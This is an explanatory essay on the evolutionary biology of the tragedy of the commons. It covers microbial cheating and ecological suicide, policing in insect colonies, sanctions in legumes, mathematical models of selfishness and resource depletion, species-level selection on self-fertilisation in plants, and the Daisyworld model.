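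In this experiment, cheating caused a component tragedy that was barely detectable until conditions changed. Cheaters may also make it harder for a population to adapt. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* uses a model adapted from the yeast work to test whether a mutation could save a population from a lethal environmental change. In the model, rescue was extremely unlikely when cheaters were present. A mutation that lets a cheater tolerate the new conditions helps little if the producers it depends on still die.

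### Bacteria that acidify themselves to death

A population without cheaters can also destroy its surroundings. *Paenibacillus*, a soil bacterium, releases acids as it feeds on glucose but can't survive in strongly acidic conditions. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew it in a medium with 1% glucose. The medium became more acidic, its pH falling from about 7 to about 4. The bacteria suddenly began to die, and after 24 hours the researchers found none alive. Bacteria survived when the medium contained enough buffer, a substance that resists changes in pH. This shows that acidity had killed the others.

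Slowing the bacteria's growth could also save them. They survived with less glucose, or with moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt. With an intermediate amount of buffer, dense cultures died while sparse ones survived. When the researchers moved 1% of such cultures into fresh medium every day, the population swung up and down, because a high density on one day led to a low density on the next.

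The bacteria die in this way even without cheaters, because none of them restrain their growth in a way a cheater could exploit. Like Hardin's herdsman, each cell gets the full benefit of its own growth but bears only a tiny part of the harm, because its acid spreads through the whole flask. A mutant that used glucose more slowly would grow less and still die with the others.

Ratzke and colleagues call this ecological suicide. It was not evolutionary suicide, because the bacteria already had the harmful trait when the experiment began. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that selection for rapid glucose use may have produced the trait earlier, which would make the deaths an end product of evolutionary suicide. Testing this directly would require growing fast and slow acidifiers in the same flask and tracking which type spreads.

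Researchers tested whether other bacteria behave like *Paenibacillus*. From a collection of 119 soil strains, they selected the 20 or so that changed the pH most. Five of these died in a weakly buffered medium but grew in a strongly buffered one. That is about a quarter of those tested, but only about 4% of the whole collection if the untested strains would all have survived.

In soil, a neighbouring species may prevent the collapse. *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria* describes a *Bacillus* strain that lowered the pH from 7.0 to 4.1 when it grew alone. Almost all its cells died within two days. When it grew with a *Delftia* strain, the pH stayed near 7.9 and the *Bacillus* survived.

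According to Ratzke and colleagues, several species of *Burkholderia* use quorum sensing to change their metabolism before they ruin their surroundings. The cells release signal molecules and respond when these build up in a dense population. Mutants without quorum sensing undergo a type of ecological suicide.

### Small founding groups

Starting each new group from only a few cells can help cooperators spread even if cheaters outgrow them in every group. Suppose two groups start with 100 cells each, one with 90 cooperators and the other with 10. The first grows to 1,000 cells, of which 880 cooperate, and the second to 200, of which 16 cooperate. The share of cooperators has fallen from 90% to 88% in the first group and from 10% to 8% in the second. But overall it has risen from 50% to 75%, because the more cooperative group grew much larger. In 2009 Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler demonstrated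 this effect with engineered *E. coli*.

Small founding groups matter because they differ more by chance, and some contain no cheaters. If 10% of cells are cheaters, a group that starts from one cell has a 90% chance of having none. The chance is 35% for a group that starts from ten cells and about 0.003% for a group that starts from 100.

Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, tested whether smaller founding groups favour every kind of cooperation in *Myxococcus*. They took populations through ten cycles of growth, starvation, germination and hunting on a layer of *E. coli*. All four stages involve cooperation. The bacteria grow, germinate and hunt better when others nearby release useful molecules. At the end of each cycle, the researchers transferred either 1% or 15% of the cells to fresh medium.

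The two treatments favoured different traits:

| Trait | After 1% transfers | After 15% transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Better than the ancestor | Similar to the ancestor |
| Spore production | Similar to the ancestor | Much worse |
| Hunting | Worse | Better in two of three clones |
| Spores that germinated within four hours | 0% | 100% |

When the researchers mixed evolved bacteria with their ancestor for two complete life cycles, bacteria from the 15% treatment did better than the ancestor, while those from the 1% treatment did about as well as the ancestor. Small transfers had preserved cooperation in making spores without making the bacteria more successful over the whole cycle.

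A 1% transfer still contained about 100,000 cells, too many to exclude a cheater unless it was rare. The traits may instead have changed together because improving one makes another worse. The researchers found a similar trade-off between making spores and germinating in natural populations of *Myxococcus*. They measured most traits in three clones from one population per treatment, and germination in only one clone from each population, so we can't tell how consistently the other populations evolved the same combination of traits.

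### Benefits that stay close

Cooperators also do better when their products stay near them. In yeast, keeping 1% of the sugar was enough to help cooperators. The *Myxococcus* signal works only between cells that are very close or touching. Hoang and colleagues, who studied it, suggest that selection may have favoured such signals over ones that spread widely, because a cheater can use a short-range signal only where enough signalling cells surround it.

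In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020) modelled soil bacteria that release enzymes to digest organic matter. They began with a single well-mixed site that could support about ten cells. Mutations slightly changed the share of food that a cell used to make enzymes, and selection favoured cells that used less. In most of the ten simulations, this share fell to the lowest level that could sustain the population, which then died out.

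In a larger model, the bacteria lived on a grid of 100 such sites. Enzyme production could now persist if digested food spread slowly between sites and small disturbances occasionally killed all the bacteria in one of them. Cells from neighbouring sites could then move in, so local extinction made room for the offspring of more productive groups, as in the phage T4 experiments.

A population that can resist the sudden arrival of pure cheaters, which make no enzyme, may still lose its enzyme in many small steps. A pure cheater starves when its site runs out of producers, but a cell that makes only slightly less enzyme than its neighbours suffers much less from the shortage it causes.

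### Cheating with a price

A mutation that stops a cell from cooperating may also remove something the cell needs for itself. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* uses quorum sensing to control the release of enzymes that digest protein. Mutants that ignore quorum-sensing signals can live on the protein that other cells digest. But the same system also controls an enzyme inside the cell that lets it feed on adenosine. Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg reported in 2012 that adding adenosine to the food limited the cheaters and prevented the population from collapsing.

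The stability of cooperation can depend on the strain. *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* compares PAO1, a common laboratory strain, with PA14, in which cheaters are more abundant. Deleting a single regulatory gene, *mexT*, made cooperation in PAO1 less stable. Results from one strain may therefore not apply even to other strains of the same species.

Cheating can have side effects in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* too. When these single-celled organisms starve, they gather into a fruiting body in which some cells die to form a stalk and others become spores. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* reports that one survey found more than 100 genes whose loss was likely to let amoebae cheat. Such mutants must arise often, but not all can spread easily. Losing one of the other genes *dimA* or *csaA* also helps amoebae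 cheat but has harmful side effects that may hold the mutants back.

### Cooperators that evolve resistance

Cooperators can also evolve ways to suppress cheaters. Infection Control Today describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly starved *Myxococcus* cooperators alongside a cheater. They let the cooperators evolve but supplied the same unevolved cheater each time. Over 20 cycles, some cooperators evolved the ability to stop the cheater from taking over the mixture. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, nobody knows how they do it, although they may release a substance that inhibits the cheater. In *Pseudomonas*, cooperators make cyanide, and cheaters lack the enzyme that would protect them from it.

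The *Myxococcus* result shows that suppression can evolve, but the experiment gave the cooperators an advantage by preventing the cheater from evolving a response. In nature, cheaters could adapt as well.

Cooperators can become resistant to cheaters without evolving specifically against them. *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* examined cooperators with a mutation that lets them start building fruiting bodies while food is still available. A cheater that made 25% of the spores among ordinary cooperators lost this large advantage among the mutants.

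During the repeated famines in Fiegna and Velicer's experiment, one of the cheaters gave rise to a new cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. The cheater had earlier acquired 14 mutations while evolving in rich liquid medium, where it had no need to make spores. According to *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs*, Phoenix appeared after cheating had caused the population to crash. In Phoenix, a single mutation had disabled a small RNA molecule that was blocking the formation of fruiting bodies.

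Phoenix could make spores without help. It displaced the original cooperators, and the cheater it descended from could not exploit it. The crash probably helped it spread by leaving few spores of any other kind. But this rescue depended on the right mutation occurring before the population died out, which is not guaranteed.

### Cheating outside the laboratory

Microbes that could cheat live in nature, but it is much less clear how often they cheat or how often they destroy a population. *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* notes that even a single *Myxococcus* fruiting body from soil can contain several genetic types. Some types make very few spores alone, and some of these poor spore-makers exploit the other types. The remaining poor spore-makers may just be defective, so counting them all as cheaters would overestimate the number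 of cheaters.

Cheaters in soil may have few strains they can exploit. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) mixed nine *Myxococcus* strains from distant places in every possible pair. All nine could make spores alone, but in most pairs the strains harmed each other and total spore production fell. Some mixed populations died out, although neither strain was a defective cheater. Mutually hostile *Myxococcus* strains also live in small, neighboring patches of soil, so a cheater that moves even a short distance may meet cells that attack it.

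*Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* tested a laboratory cheater against cooperators other than its parent strain. The cheater could exploit very few of them, and none of the natural strains. Laboratory experiments usually pair a cheater with its parent strain or a close relative, which makes exploitation much easier. In soil, a new cheater would also begin among its relatives, but could have trouble spreading beyond them.

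How well cells were fed before starvation also affects cheating. Schaal and colleagues grew two *Myxococcus* cheaters and a cooperator in either rich or poor medium, then mixed each cheater with the cooperator and starved them. The cheaters had an advantage when both strains had grown in rich medium, but it generally shrank or disappeared when either had grown in poor medium. Growth in poor medium also prevented exploitation between some pairs of natural strains. It had no detectable effect on how many spores each strain made alone, so it must have changed how the strains affected each other. If bacteria in soil are often short of food, experiments that begin with rich broth will overstate how much they cheat.

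The best evidence on long-term outcomes in nature comes from the genes of social amoebae. *Do cheaters have an evolutionary advantage?* (2015) reports that the genetic patterns suggest long-lasting "trench warfare" between cheaters and cooperators, with neither side able to win. If either side regularly won, the winning version of a gene would keep replacing the others. The researcher Ostrowski said it was still unclear what stops either side from taking over. High relatedness is one likely reason. Strassmann and Queller discuss it in *Evolution of Cooperation and Control of Cheating in a Social Microbe* (2011), along with resistance to cheaters and the side effects of cheating. When researchers kept relatedness low in the laboratory, amoebae evolved that could no longer form fruiting bodies.

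## How do policing and limits on selfish gain prevent ruin?

Policing prevents ruin by leaving individuals nothing to gain from selfish behaviour, and it can work even among individuals that are barely related. Honeybee workers, for example, eat nearly every egg that other workers lay, and fewer than one worker in a thousand lays any. Without policing, selfishness can still stop short of ruin if extra competition brings little extra gain, if individuals bear the damage they cause, or if depletion of the resource makes restraint advantageous.

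### Paying to suppress competition

In Frank's basic model, selfishness settles at 1 − *r*, so a group of ten strangers produces only a tenth of what it could. In 1995 Frank added a second trait, the effort that individuals put into suppressing competition within their group. Let *a* be one individual's policing effort, from 0 to 1, *A* the group's average, and *c* the cost of full effort. In the form given by Dionisio and Gordo, in *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation*, an individual's success is

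*w* = [*A* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z*] × (1 − *ca*) × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*]

As before, *z* is the individual's selfishness and *Z* is the group's average. Policing makes shares more equal, and at *A* = 1 every individual gets the same share, however selfish it is. Policing also prevents a fraction *A* of the damage to the group's output.

Suppose that nobody polices in groups of ten strangers, so everyone's success is 0.1. A mutant then polices with an effort of 0.1, at a cost *c* of 0.2. The group's average effort rises to 0.01, which raises its output from 0.1 to 0.109. The mutant pays 2% of its share and ends up with 0.107, more than individuals in other groups, so policing spreads. In general, rare policing spreads if

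*r* < 1 − *c*

Low relatedness helps because strangers waste more on competition, which leaves more to save. Close relatives already hold back, so policing them achieves less.

The mutant's nine neighbours get the full 0.109 and pay nothing. Policing is therefore a public good, and individuals can free-ride on it as they can on any other. The same equation shows how much this matters. As policing spreads among the ten strangers, selfishness rises to its maximum, because a share of the larger output is worth more. The policing effort then settles at *r*/[*c*(1 + *r*)], or at 1 if that is smaller:

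| Cost of full policing | Policing effort that selection favours | Resulting success | Success if everyone policed fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In a group of ten strangers with a policing cost of 0.2, everyone would do about twice as well under full policing, but an individual that cut its own effort would save the whole cost of that effort and lose only a tenth of the benefit. Policing becomes complete once its cost is low enough for that individual share of the benefit to outweigh it, which means below about 0.09 for ten strangers and below about 0.001 for a thousand. Low relatedness therefore makes it easier for policing to start but harder for it to become complete.

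The burden may also fall unevenly. Frank (1996) found that small differences in vigour or resources affect who pays for policing.

### Workers that eat each other's eggs

In many bees, wasps and ants, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to her brothers or nephews, so selection favours some laying. If every worker laid eggs instead of working, the colony would die. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that without policing, the share of workers that lay in large colonies should settle at (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness among workers. This gives 14% if the queen mates with one male and 54% in honeybees, whose queens mate with about ten.

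Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. They scored policing at 0% if workers' eggs survived as well as the queen's and at 100% if none survived. They counted a worker as reproductive if she had active ovaries. Six of the species show the range:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, with a queen | Reproductive workers, without a queen |
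|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 12% |
| *Vespula rufa* | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20% |
| *Dolichovespula norwegica* | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective, even after accounting for shared ancestry. When a colony loses its queen, policing stops, and more workers reproduce in species with lower relatedness, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Relatedness alone can't explain why this pattern reverses in colonies with a queen, where honeybee workers are the least related of all and the least likely to reproduce.

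However, ten species are a small sample, and the comparison within each species is less consistent. In *D. norwegica* and *P. chinensis*, the share of reproductive workers is no lower in colonies with a queen than in colonies without one. Policing seems to deter workers most where low relatedness would otherwise lead many of them to lay eggs.

Workers can benefit from policing when they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. A honeybee worker has a relatedness of 0.25 to the queen's sons but about 0.15 to another worker's sons, so eating other workers' eggs helps her replace their sons with closer relatives. If the queen had mated only once, the worker's relatedness to another worker's sons would be 0.375, and this benefit would disappear. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report a comparison of 90 species that fits this reasoning. Workers' sons made up an average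 of 0.14% of adult males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons.

An earlier comparison of 50 species found no effect of relatedness on who produced the males. Workers also police in some species whose queens mate once, including the hornet, so policing must have other benefits. It may force workers that would otherwise lay eggs to work, and in some species the workers that police also lay eggs. Eating an egg takes little effort, which probably limits the free-riding problem.

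Honeybee workers also control which larvae become queens by limiting their food. Only about 0.01% of females become queens, although 56% would if larvae could choose what was best for their own genes. In *Melipona* stingless bees, future queens and workers grow in sealed cells of the same size, so workers can't keep larvae from becoming queens by limiting their food. Up to 20% of females become queens, which matches the prediction for a species whose queens mate once. Workers kill the surplus queens, but the colony still loses the workers that those larvae could have become.

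### How individuals evade policing

Policing selects for ways to evade it. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in small worker cells develop into dwarf queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens reared but head only 22% of colonies. Workers of some Asian honeybees lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that eats their eggs.

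Evasion of policing is most destructive in a lineage of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*. Its workers enter colonies of another African subspecies and lay eggs that the residents fail to remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Cape workers can produce daughters without mating, and in a host colony these daughters lay eggs instead of foraging. The colony dwindles and dies, but the lineage survives by spreading to new colonies, much as killer mites do.

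Policing that depends on recognition can fail suddenly. Host workers still destroy their own sisters' eggs, but this doesn't protect them from eggs they can't recognise.

### Punishment that benefits the punisher

Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria in nodules on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, which takes energy they could use to grow. One plant may house several strains, so a strain that supplied no nitrogen could live off a plant that the others kept healthy. Experiments on soybeans showed that plants cut resources to nodules that supply no nitrogen. According to *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), legumes do this by limiting the oxygen supply and making the nodules smaller.

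The plant keeps the benefit of these sanctions, so it gains nothing by leaving them to others. Relatedness between plant and bacteria is irrelevant. The plant does have to punish the right nodules, and cutting supplies to a nodule that contained both helpful and unhelpful bacteria would harm both.

Reef fish also punish partners of another species. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes bite off mucus instead. The larger fish respond by chasing the cleaner or switching to another one. Cleaners bite off less mucus after a chase, so the fish that punishes gets better service itself.

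Genes that suppress selfish sex chromosomes also gain directly. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each chromosome of a pair an equal chance of transmission. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, credits Egbert Leigh with recognising that this equal chance limits competition. If no chromosome can gain an advantage over its partner, a gene can spread only by helping its carrier to leave more offspring. A driving sex chromosome gets into more than its fair half of the offspring, and suppressors spread because their carriers produce more of the scarcer sex. This can prevent extinction only if a suppressor arises before the population dies out.

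### When extra effort brings little gain

Foster, in *Diminishing returns in social evolution*, argues that the tragedy of the commons is often mild because both cooperation and competition bring diminishing returns. Frank's model assumes that a group's output falls in proportion to its members' selfishness. Suppose instead that output is 1 − *Z*^*k*, where a higher *k* means that a little cooperation achieves more. If *k* is 5, a group whose members put half their effort into cooperation produces 97% of the maximum. For groups of five strangers, where *r* is 0.2, Foster's equations give these results:

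| *k* | Selfishness | Output, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Individuals become more selfish as *k* rises, but the group loses less because the effort they withdraw would have achieved little. If the returns from competition diminish in a similar way, individuals become less selfish, and output can again reach about 0.7.

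Making competition more harmful doesn't help in this model. If each unit of competition does twice the damage, individuals compete half as much and the total loss stays the same.

Vampire bats illustrate diminishing returns. A bat that is full of blood can't use all of it efficiently, so it loses little by feeding a starving roost-mate, which benefits most from the first mouthfuls. About 18% of bats fail to feed on a given night, so the group needs only modest donations. Foster's model predicts nearly ideal sharing above a relatedness of about 0.05, and the bats' average relatedness is between 0.08 and 0.1. This agreement is suggestive at best, because the model is simple and treats the time until a bat starves as a measure of its reproductive success.

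Returns can also accelerate, which makes the tragedy worse. If a single closed group makes up the whole population, diminishing returns from cooperation give no protection, because *r* is zero and output falls to zero whatever the value of *k*. Selfishness stops earlier only if competing harder eventually lowers the competitor's own success. For example, a wasp that fights for the chance to lay eggs may be injured so badly that she lays fewer.

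### Exclusive control of a resource

Herders can protect a pasture by dividing it, so that each of them bears the damage from their own cattle. Dionisio and Gordo represent this by letting a fraction *g* of the damage fall on the individual that causes it, while the group shares the rest. An individual's success is then

*w* = (*z*/*Z*)[1 − *gz* − (1 − *g*)*Z*]

In a single large, closed group, selfishness settles at 1/(1 + *g*) and output at *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the share of their own damage that individuals bear. Output is zero if everyone shares all the damage, a third of the maximum if individuals bear half of their own damage, and half the maximum if they bear all of it. Some waste remains because individuals still gain by taking a larger share than their neighbours. But exclusive control works without relatedness or competition between groups, whereas cooperation in Frank's basic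 model needs both.

Because excluding others usually takes effort, Dionisio and Gordo also modelled exclusion as an evolving trait that carries a fitness penalty *c* for its bearer and benefits the whole group. It spreads when *r* < 1 − *c*, the same condition as for policing. The conditions match partly because they assume that exclusion both reduces the total damage and shifts it onto those who cause it. They count the soybean's sanctions as exclusion because the plant makes each nodule bear the consequences of its own bacteria's behaviour.

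Excluding others from a resource does not prevent ruin if the damage spreads beyond the part each individual controls. A plant with its own patch of light would shade only itself by growing taller, but the acid from one *Paenibacillus* cell reaches the others in its flask.

### When depletion makes restraint pay

Depletion can itself make selfishness less profitable. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled a population in which individuals meet in pairs and are either restrained or greedy. Let *x* be the share that are restrained and *n* the state of the resource, from 0 when depleted to 1 when full. The resource changes at the rate

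d*n*/d*t* = *n*(1 − *n*)[*θx* − (1 − *x*)]

where *θ* is the rate at which restrained individuals restore the resource, relative to the rate at which greedy ones degrade it. If *θ* is 2, the resource recovers whenever more than a third of the population is restrained.

Greed pays when the resource is full, so greedy individuals spread and run it down. If restraint pays when the resource is depleted, restrained individuals then spread and the resource recovers, which makes greed profitable again. Weitz and colleagues give one example in which the resulting cycles widen and another in which they die away:

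| | Widening cycles | Cycles that die away |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of restraint when depleted, with a restrained partner | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Advantage of restraint when depleted, with a greedy partner | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Advantage of greed when full, with a restrained partner | 0.5 | 3 |
| Advantage of greed when full, with a greedy partner | 0.25 | 1 |

When the cycles die away, the resource settles at about 40% of its maximum, even though greed has the higher payoff in that example while the resource is full. A large reward for restraint among greedy partners when the resource is depleted helps prevent ruin. Without any such reward, the resource falls to zero in this model, whether greed always has the higher payoff or restraint has it only among restrained partners. How quickly the resource responds to behaviour doesn't affect whether the cycles widen or die away.

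Mandal and colleagues found that stable cycles are also possible when the same individuals meet repeatedly and respond to each other's previous behaviour.

Depletion can prevent ruin only if it reverses the advantage of selfish behaviour, which often doesn't happen. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's harvesting model, a more intense harvester gains less as its food becomes scarce, but still outcompetes its rivals until the food is gone. Yeast are closer to the cycling model, because scarce glucose favours the cells that make invertase. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* gives fisheries as another case where the relative reward of intensive harvesting depends on how much of the stock is left.

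Weitz and colleagues also assume that the resource can recover from almost nothing. As the cycles widen, the resource falls closer to zero each time and stays near zero longer. A resource with a strong Allee effect would die out the first time it fell below its threshold.

### Several populations that share one resource

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) extends the model to several populations. One is responsible, meaning that its members' incentives would sustain the resource if no other population used it. The rest are greedy, meaning that their members always gain by consuming heavily. Each greedy population has a decision-maker, such as a government or a firm, that chooses a rate of extraction to maximise its take, which is that rate multiplied by the long-run level of the resource.

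As the greedy populations extract more, a larger share of the responsible population has to consume less. With the rates in Vahmian and Paarporn's examples, 29% of its members consume little when no other population uses the resource. This share rises to 64% when the greedy populations extract a total of 0.5, and to 100% when they extract 1. Above 1, the responsible population can't compensate, and the resource collapses.

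As the number of greedy populations grows, their total extraction approaches the most the resource can bear. How much of the resource remains depends on the advantage of restraint over greed in the responsible population when the resource is nearly depleted. If a restrained member among other restrained members has an advantage of 0.8 over a greedy one, the resource stays at 28% of its maximum. With an advantage of 0.2, it falls to 9%. If greed has the advantage under those conditions, the resource approaches zero as the number of greedy populations grows. In each case, the amount any one greedy population takes approaches zero.

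Even the outcomes in which the resource survives are fragile. When total extraction is exactly 1, the limit, the resource could settle anywhere between zero and the levels just given, and Vahmian and Paarporn assume the highest. Ruin can also persist because, when the other greedy populations already extract more than the resource can bear, a greedy population cannot save it by cutting back and so has no reason to.

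The decision-makers avoid the limit, or stop at it, because they would get nothing from a ruined resource. Natural selection works without such foresight, and heavier extraction yields more at any given level of the resource. If populations grew in proportion to what they took, selection would therefore favour heavier extraction even beyond the point of collapse.

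## Can selection among species or planets favour restraint?

Selection among species can favour restraint, because a species whose members compete destructively is more likely to die out and be replaced. The process takes millions of years and needs many species. It can't work in the same way on a whole planet, whose inhabitants share one atmosphere and have no known rivals to replace them if they ruin it. Some biologists think life can still arrive at a stable climate by trial and error. Earth's history is poor evidence of how often this happens, since nobody would be here to study it if life had died out.

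### Species that weaken themselves

Species-level selection occurs when a species' traits affect how soon it dies out or how often it splits into new species. Haldane suggested in 1939 that a species can be too well adapted, because a very efficient one may destroy its food and starve. He thought this might explain why animals and plants are "not quite such ruthlessly efficient strugglers" as Darwin's theory alone would predict.

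Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues modelled this idea in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* (2007). Two species eat overlapping kinds of food. Members of the first can fight one another for a larger share, but fighting leaves the species with less to put into offspring. Members of the second never fight. If the first species lives alone, its numbers fall only slightly when fighting evolves. If neither species fights, the two coexist in equal numbers. But if fighting evolves in the first species while the second is present, the second can drive the first extinct.

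A species that wastes half its food on fights needs twice as much food to maintain its numbers. It can survive alone, but Tilman's rule predicts that a peaceful competitor can eat the shared food down to a level at which the fighters starve. A component tragedy can therefore be fatal without evolutionary suicide. Similarly, in experiments on rotifers, which are microscopic water animals, investing more in sexual reproduction didn't lower a species' density when it lived alone, but it raised the risk that other species would displace it.

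Rankin and colleagues then simulated many species for 3,000 generations. Species differed in their incentive for selfishness, meaning how much an individual could gain by competing harder, and a species died out if its density fell below a threshold. Among species that lived alone, extinctions roughly halved the median incentive. When species competed and could split into new ones, the median fell to about a quarter of its starting value. The model included neither kin selection nor selection among local groups.

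In most of the surviving species, individuals gained little from selfishness. Their food might be too scattered to defend, for example, or cheating might have harmful side effects, as the loss of *dimA* does in social amoebae. Selection within a species does not create such safeguards for the species' benefit, but species that happen to have them last longer.

Living species would look much the same if selfishness had never benefited individuals enough to cause many extinctions. Rankin and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a test using species that people have introduced to new places. If species-level selection matters, species with intense internal conflict should fail more often against unfamiliar competitors, and extreme conflict should be rarer in communities with many species.

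### Plants that fertilise themselves

The best evidence that selection among species can oppose selection within them comes from flowering plants. Many reject their own pollen through a genetic system called self-incompatibility. Mutations often disable this system, and in some families no species is known to have regained it.

A plant that can fertilise itself has two immediate advantages. It can set seed when pollinators or mates are scarce. It also passes two copies of its genes to each of its own seeds and can still pollinate a neighbour, so it transmits three copies for every two that an outcrossing plant does. The second advantage can disappear if inbred seedlings are weak. In the long run, self-fertilisation reduces genetic variation and lets harmful mutations build up. The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins argued in 1957 that it is an evolutionary dead end.

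If self-incompatibility is easily lost and seldom regained, it should eventually disappear. In *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (2010), Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues studied why it persists in the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes. They found that self-incompatible lineages diversify faster than self-compatible ones, meaning that their speciation rate exceeds their extinction rate by a larger margin.

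Let *d* be the difference in net diversification between the two kinds of lineage, and let *q* be the rate at which lineages lose self-incompatibility. If nothing else matters, the share of species that keep it settles at

1 − *q*/*d*

If *q* is 0.2 per million years and *d* is 0.4, half of the species remain self-incompatible. If *d* is less than *q*, the trait disappears. Selection among species can therefore maintain a trait that individual lineages keep losing, but only if the trait's advantage offsets those losses.

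The statistical method behind the nightshade result sometimes attributes an unmeasured trait's effect to the trait being studied. Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, therefore re-examined the family using 651 species and 29 models, some of which included an unobserved factor. Self-incompatible species still diversified faster, although the unobserved factor also had an effect. Extra sets of chromosomes, which disable self-incompatibility in this family, seemed to slow diversification when considered alone, but the breeding system explained most of the difference.

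Freyman and Höhna (2018), in *Stochastic Character Mapping of State-Dependent Diversification Reveals the Tempo of Evolutionary Decline*, estimated how long the disadvantage takes to appear. They studied 292 of the roughly 650 species in the evening primrose family and allowed for a hidden factor with two states, which I shall call fast and slow here only in the table's labels:

| Hidden state | Can plants fertilise themselves? | New species per lineage per million years | Extinctions per lineage per million years | Net rate |
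|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | No | 0.65 | 0.10 | +0.55 |
| Fast | Yes | 1.66 | 1.36 | +0.30 |
| Slow | No | 0.16 | 0.04 | +0.13 |
| Slow | Yes | 0.12 | 0.35 | −0.23 |

Lineages that lost self-incompatibility often did so in the fast state. They then formed new species in a burst and kept increasing for about 2 million years on average before they entered the slow state and began to decline. At a net rate of −0.23, the number of species halves about every 3 million years. By these estimates, *Fuchsia* and *Clarkia* are already in decline, while the willowherbs, *Epilobium*, are still in their burst. The data show only whether a species can fertilise itself, not how often it does, which may be one reason the delay before decline varies so much.

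Self-compatible lineages also diversify more slowly in at least four plant families, according to *How rapidly do self‐compatible populations evolve selfing?*. Competition may contribute to their extinctions, much as it does in the model of fighting species. *Competitive ability depends on mating system and ploidy level across Capsella* reports that self-fertilising species of Capsella, a genus of small weeds, compete poorly. They can live on disturbed ground where competitors are few, but may die out as other plants move in.

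The evidence from plants shows that selection among species can act against a trait, such as self-fertilisation, that helps in the short term but harms in the long term. Self-fertilisation doesn't use up a shared resource, however, so it is not a tragedy of the commons, and the evidence doesn't establish how often such selection has removed species that overused their food.

### Why the filter needs time and many lineages

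Species-level selection acts far too slowly to stop a harmful trait from spreading within a species. It can only change which species remain afterwards. Two million years is two million generations for an annual plant, whereas Hamilton's driving Y chromosome could destroy a population in 15 generations.

A single lineage is also likely to lose its safeguard before it makes any difference. Freyman and Höhna estimate that self-incompatibility disappears at a rate of 0.22 per lineage per million years, which gives one lineage an 11% chance of keeping it for 10 million years. Of 300 such lineages, about 33 would keep it that long even if none of them split, and those 33 could found new species.

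The restrained species must also survive the damage that greedy ones do. If two species graze the same pasture and one of them destroys it, both starve. Extinction favours restraint only when it mainly eliminates the species that caused it, which is least likely when the shared resource is the atmosphere.

### Gaia and Daisyworld

In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things collectively keep Earth's atmosphere and climate suitable for life. The Sun has grown about a third brighter since Earth's early history, yet the planet has stayed habitable. Critics asked how organisms could regulate a climate without foresight.

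Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with a model planet called Daisyworld. Black and white daisies both grow best at 22.5°C. Black daisies absorb sunlight, which warms them and the planet, while white daisies reflect it, which cools both. On a cold planet, black daisies are closer to their best temperature, so they spread and warm it. As the star brightens, the black daisies overheat and white ones replace them.

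With the usual settings for the model, bare ground reflects half of the sunlight, black daisies a quarter and white daisies three-quarters. The equations then give these results:

| Brightness of the star | Temperature of a bare planet | Temperature with daisies | Ground covered by black daisies | Ground covered by white daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10°C | 25°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 27°C | 22°C | 27% | 40% |
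| 1.2 | 41°C | 20°C | 10% | 57% |

As the star becomes 50% brighter, the planet cools slightly. No daisy sacrifices anything, because the colour that keeps a daisy at a suitable temperature also moves the planet's temperature towards that level.

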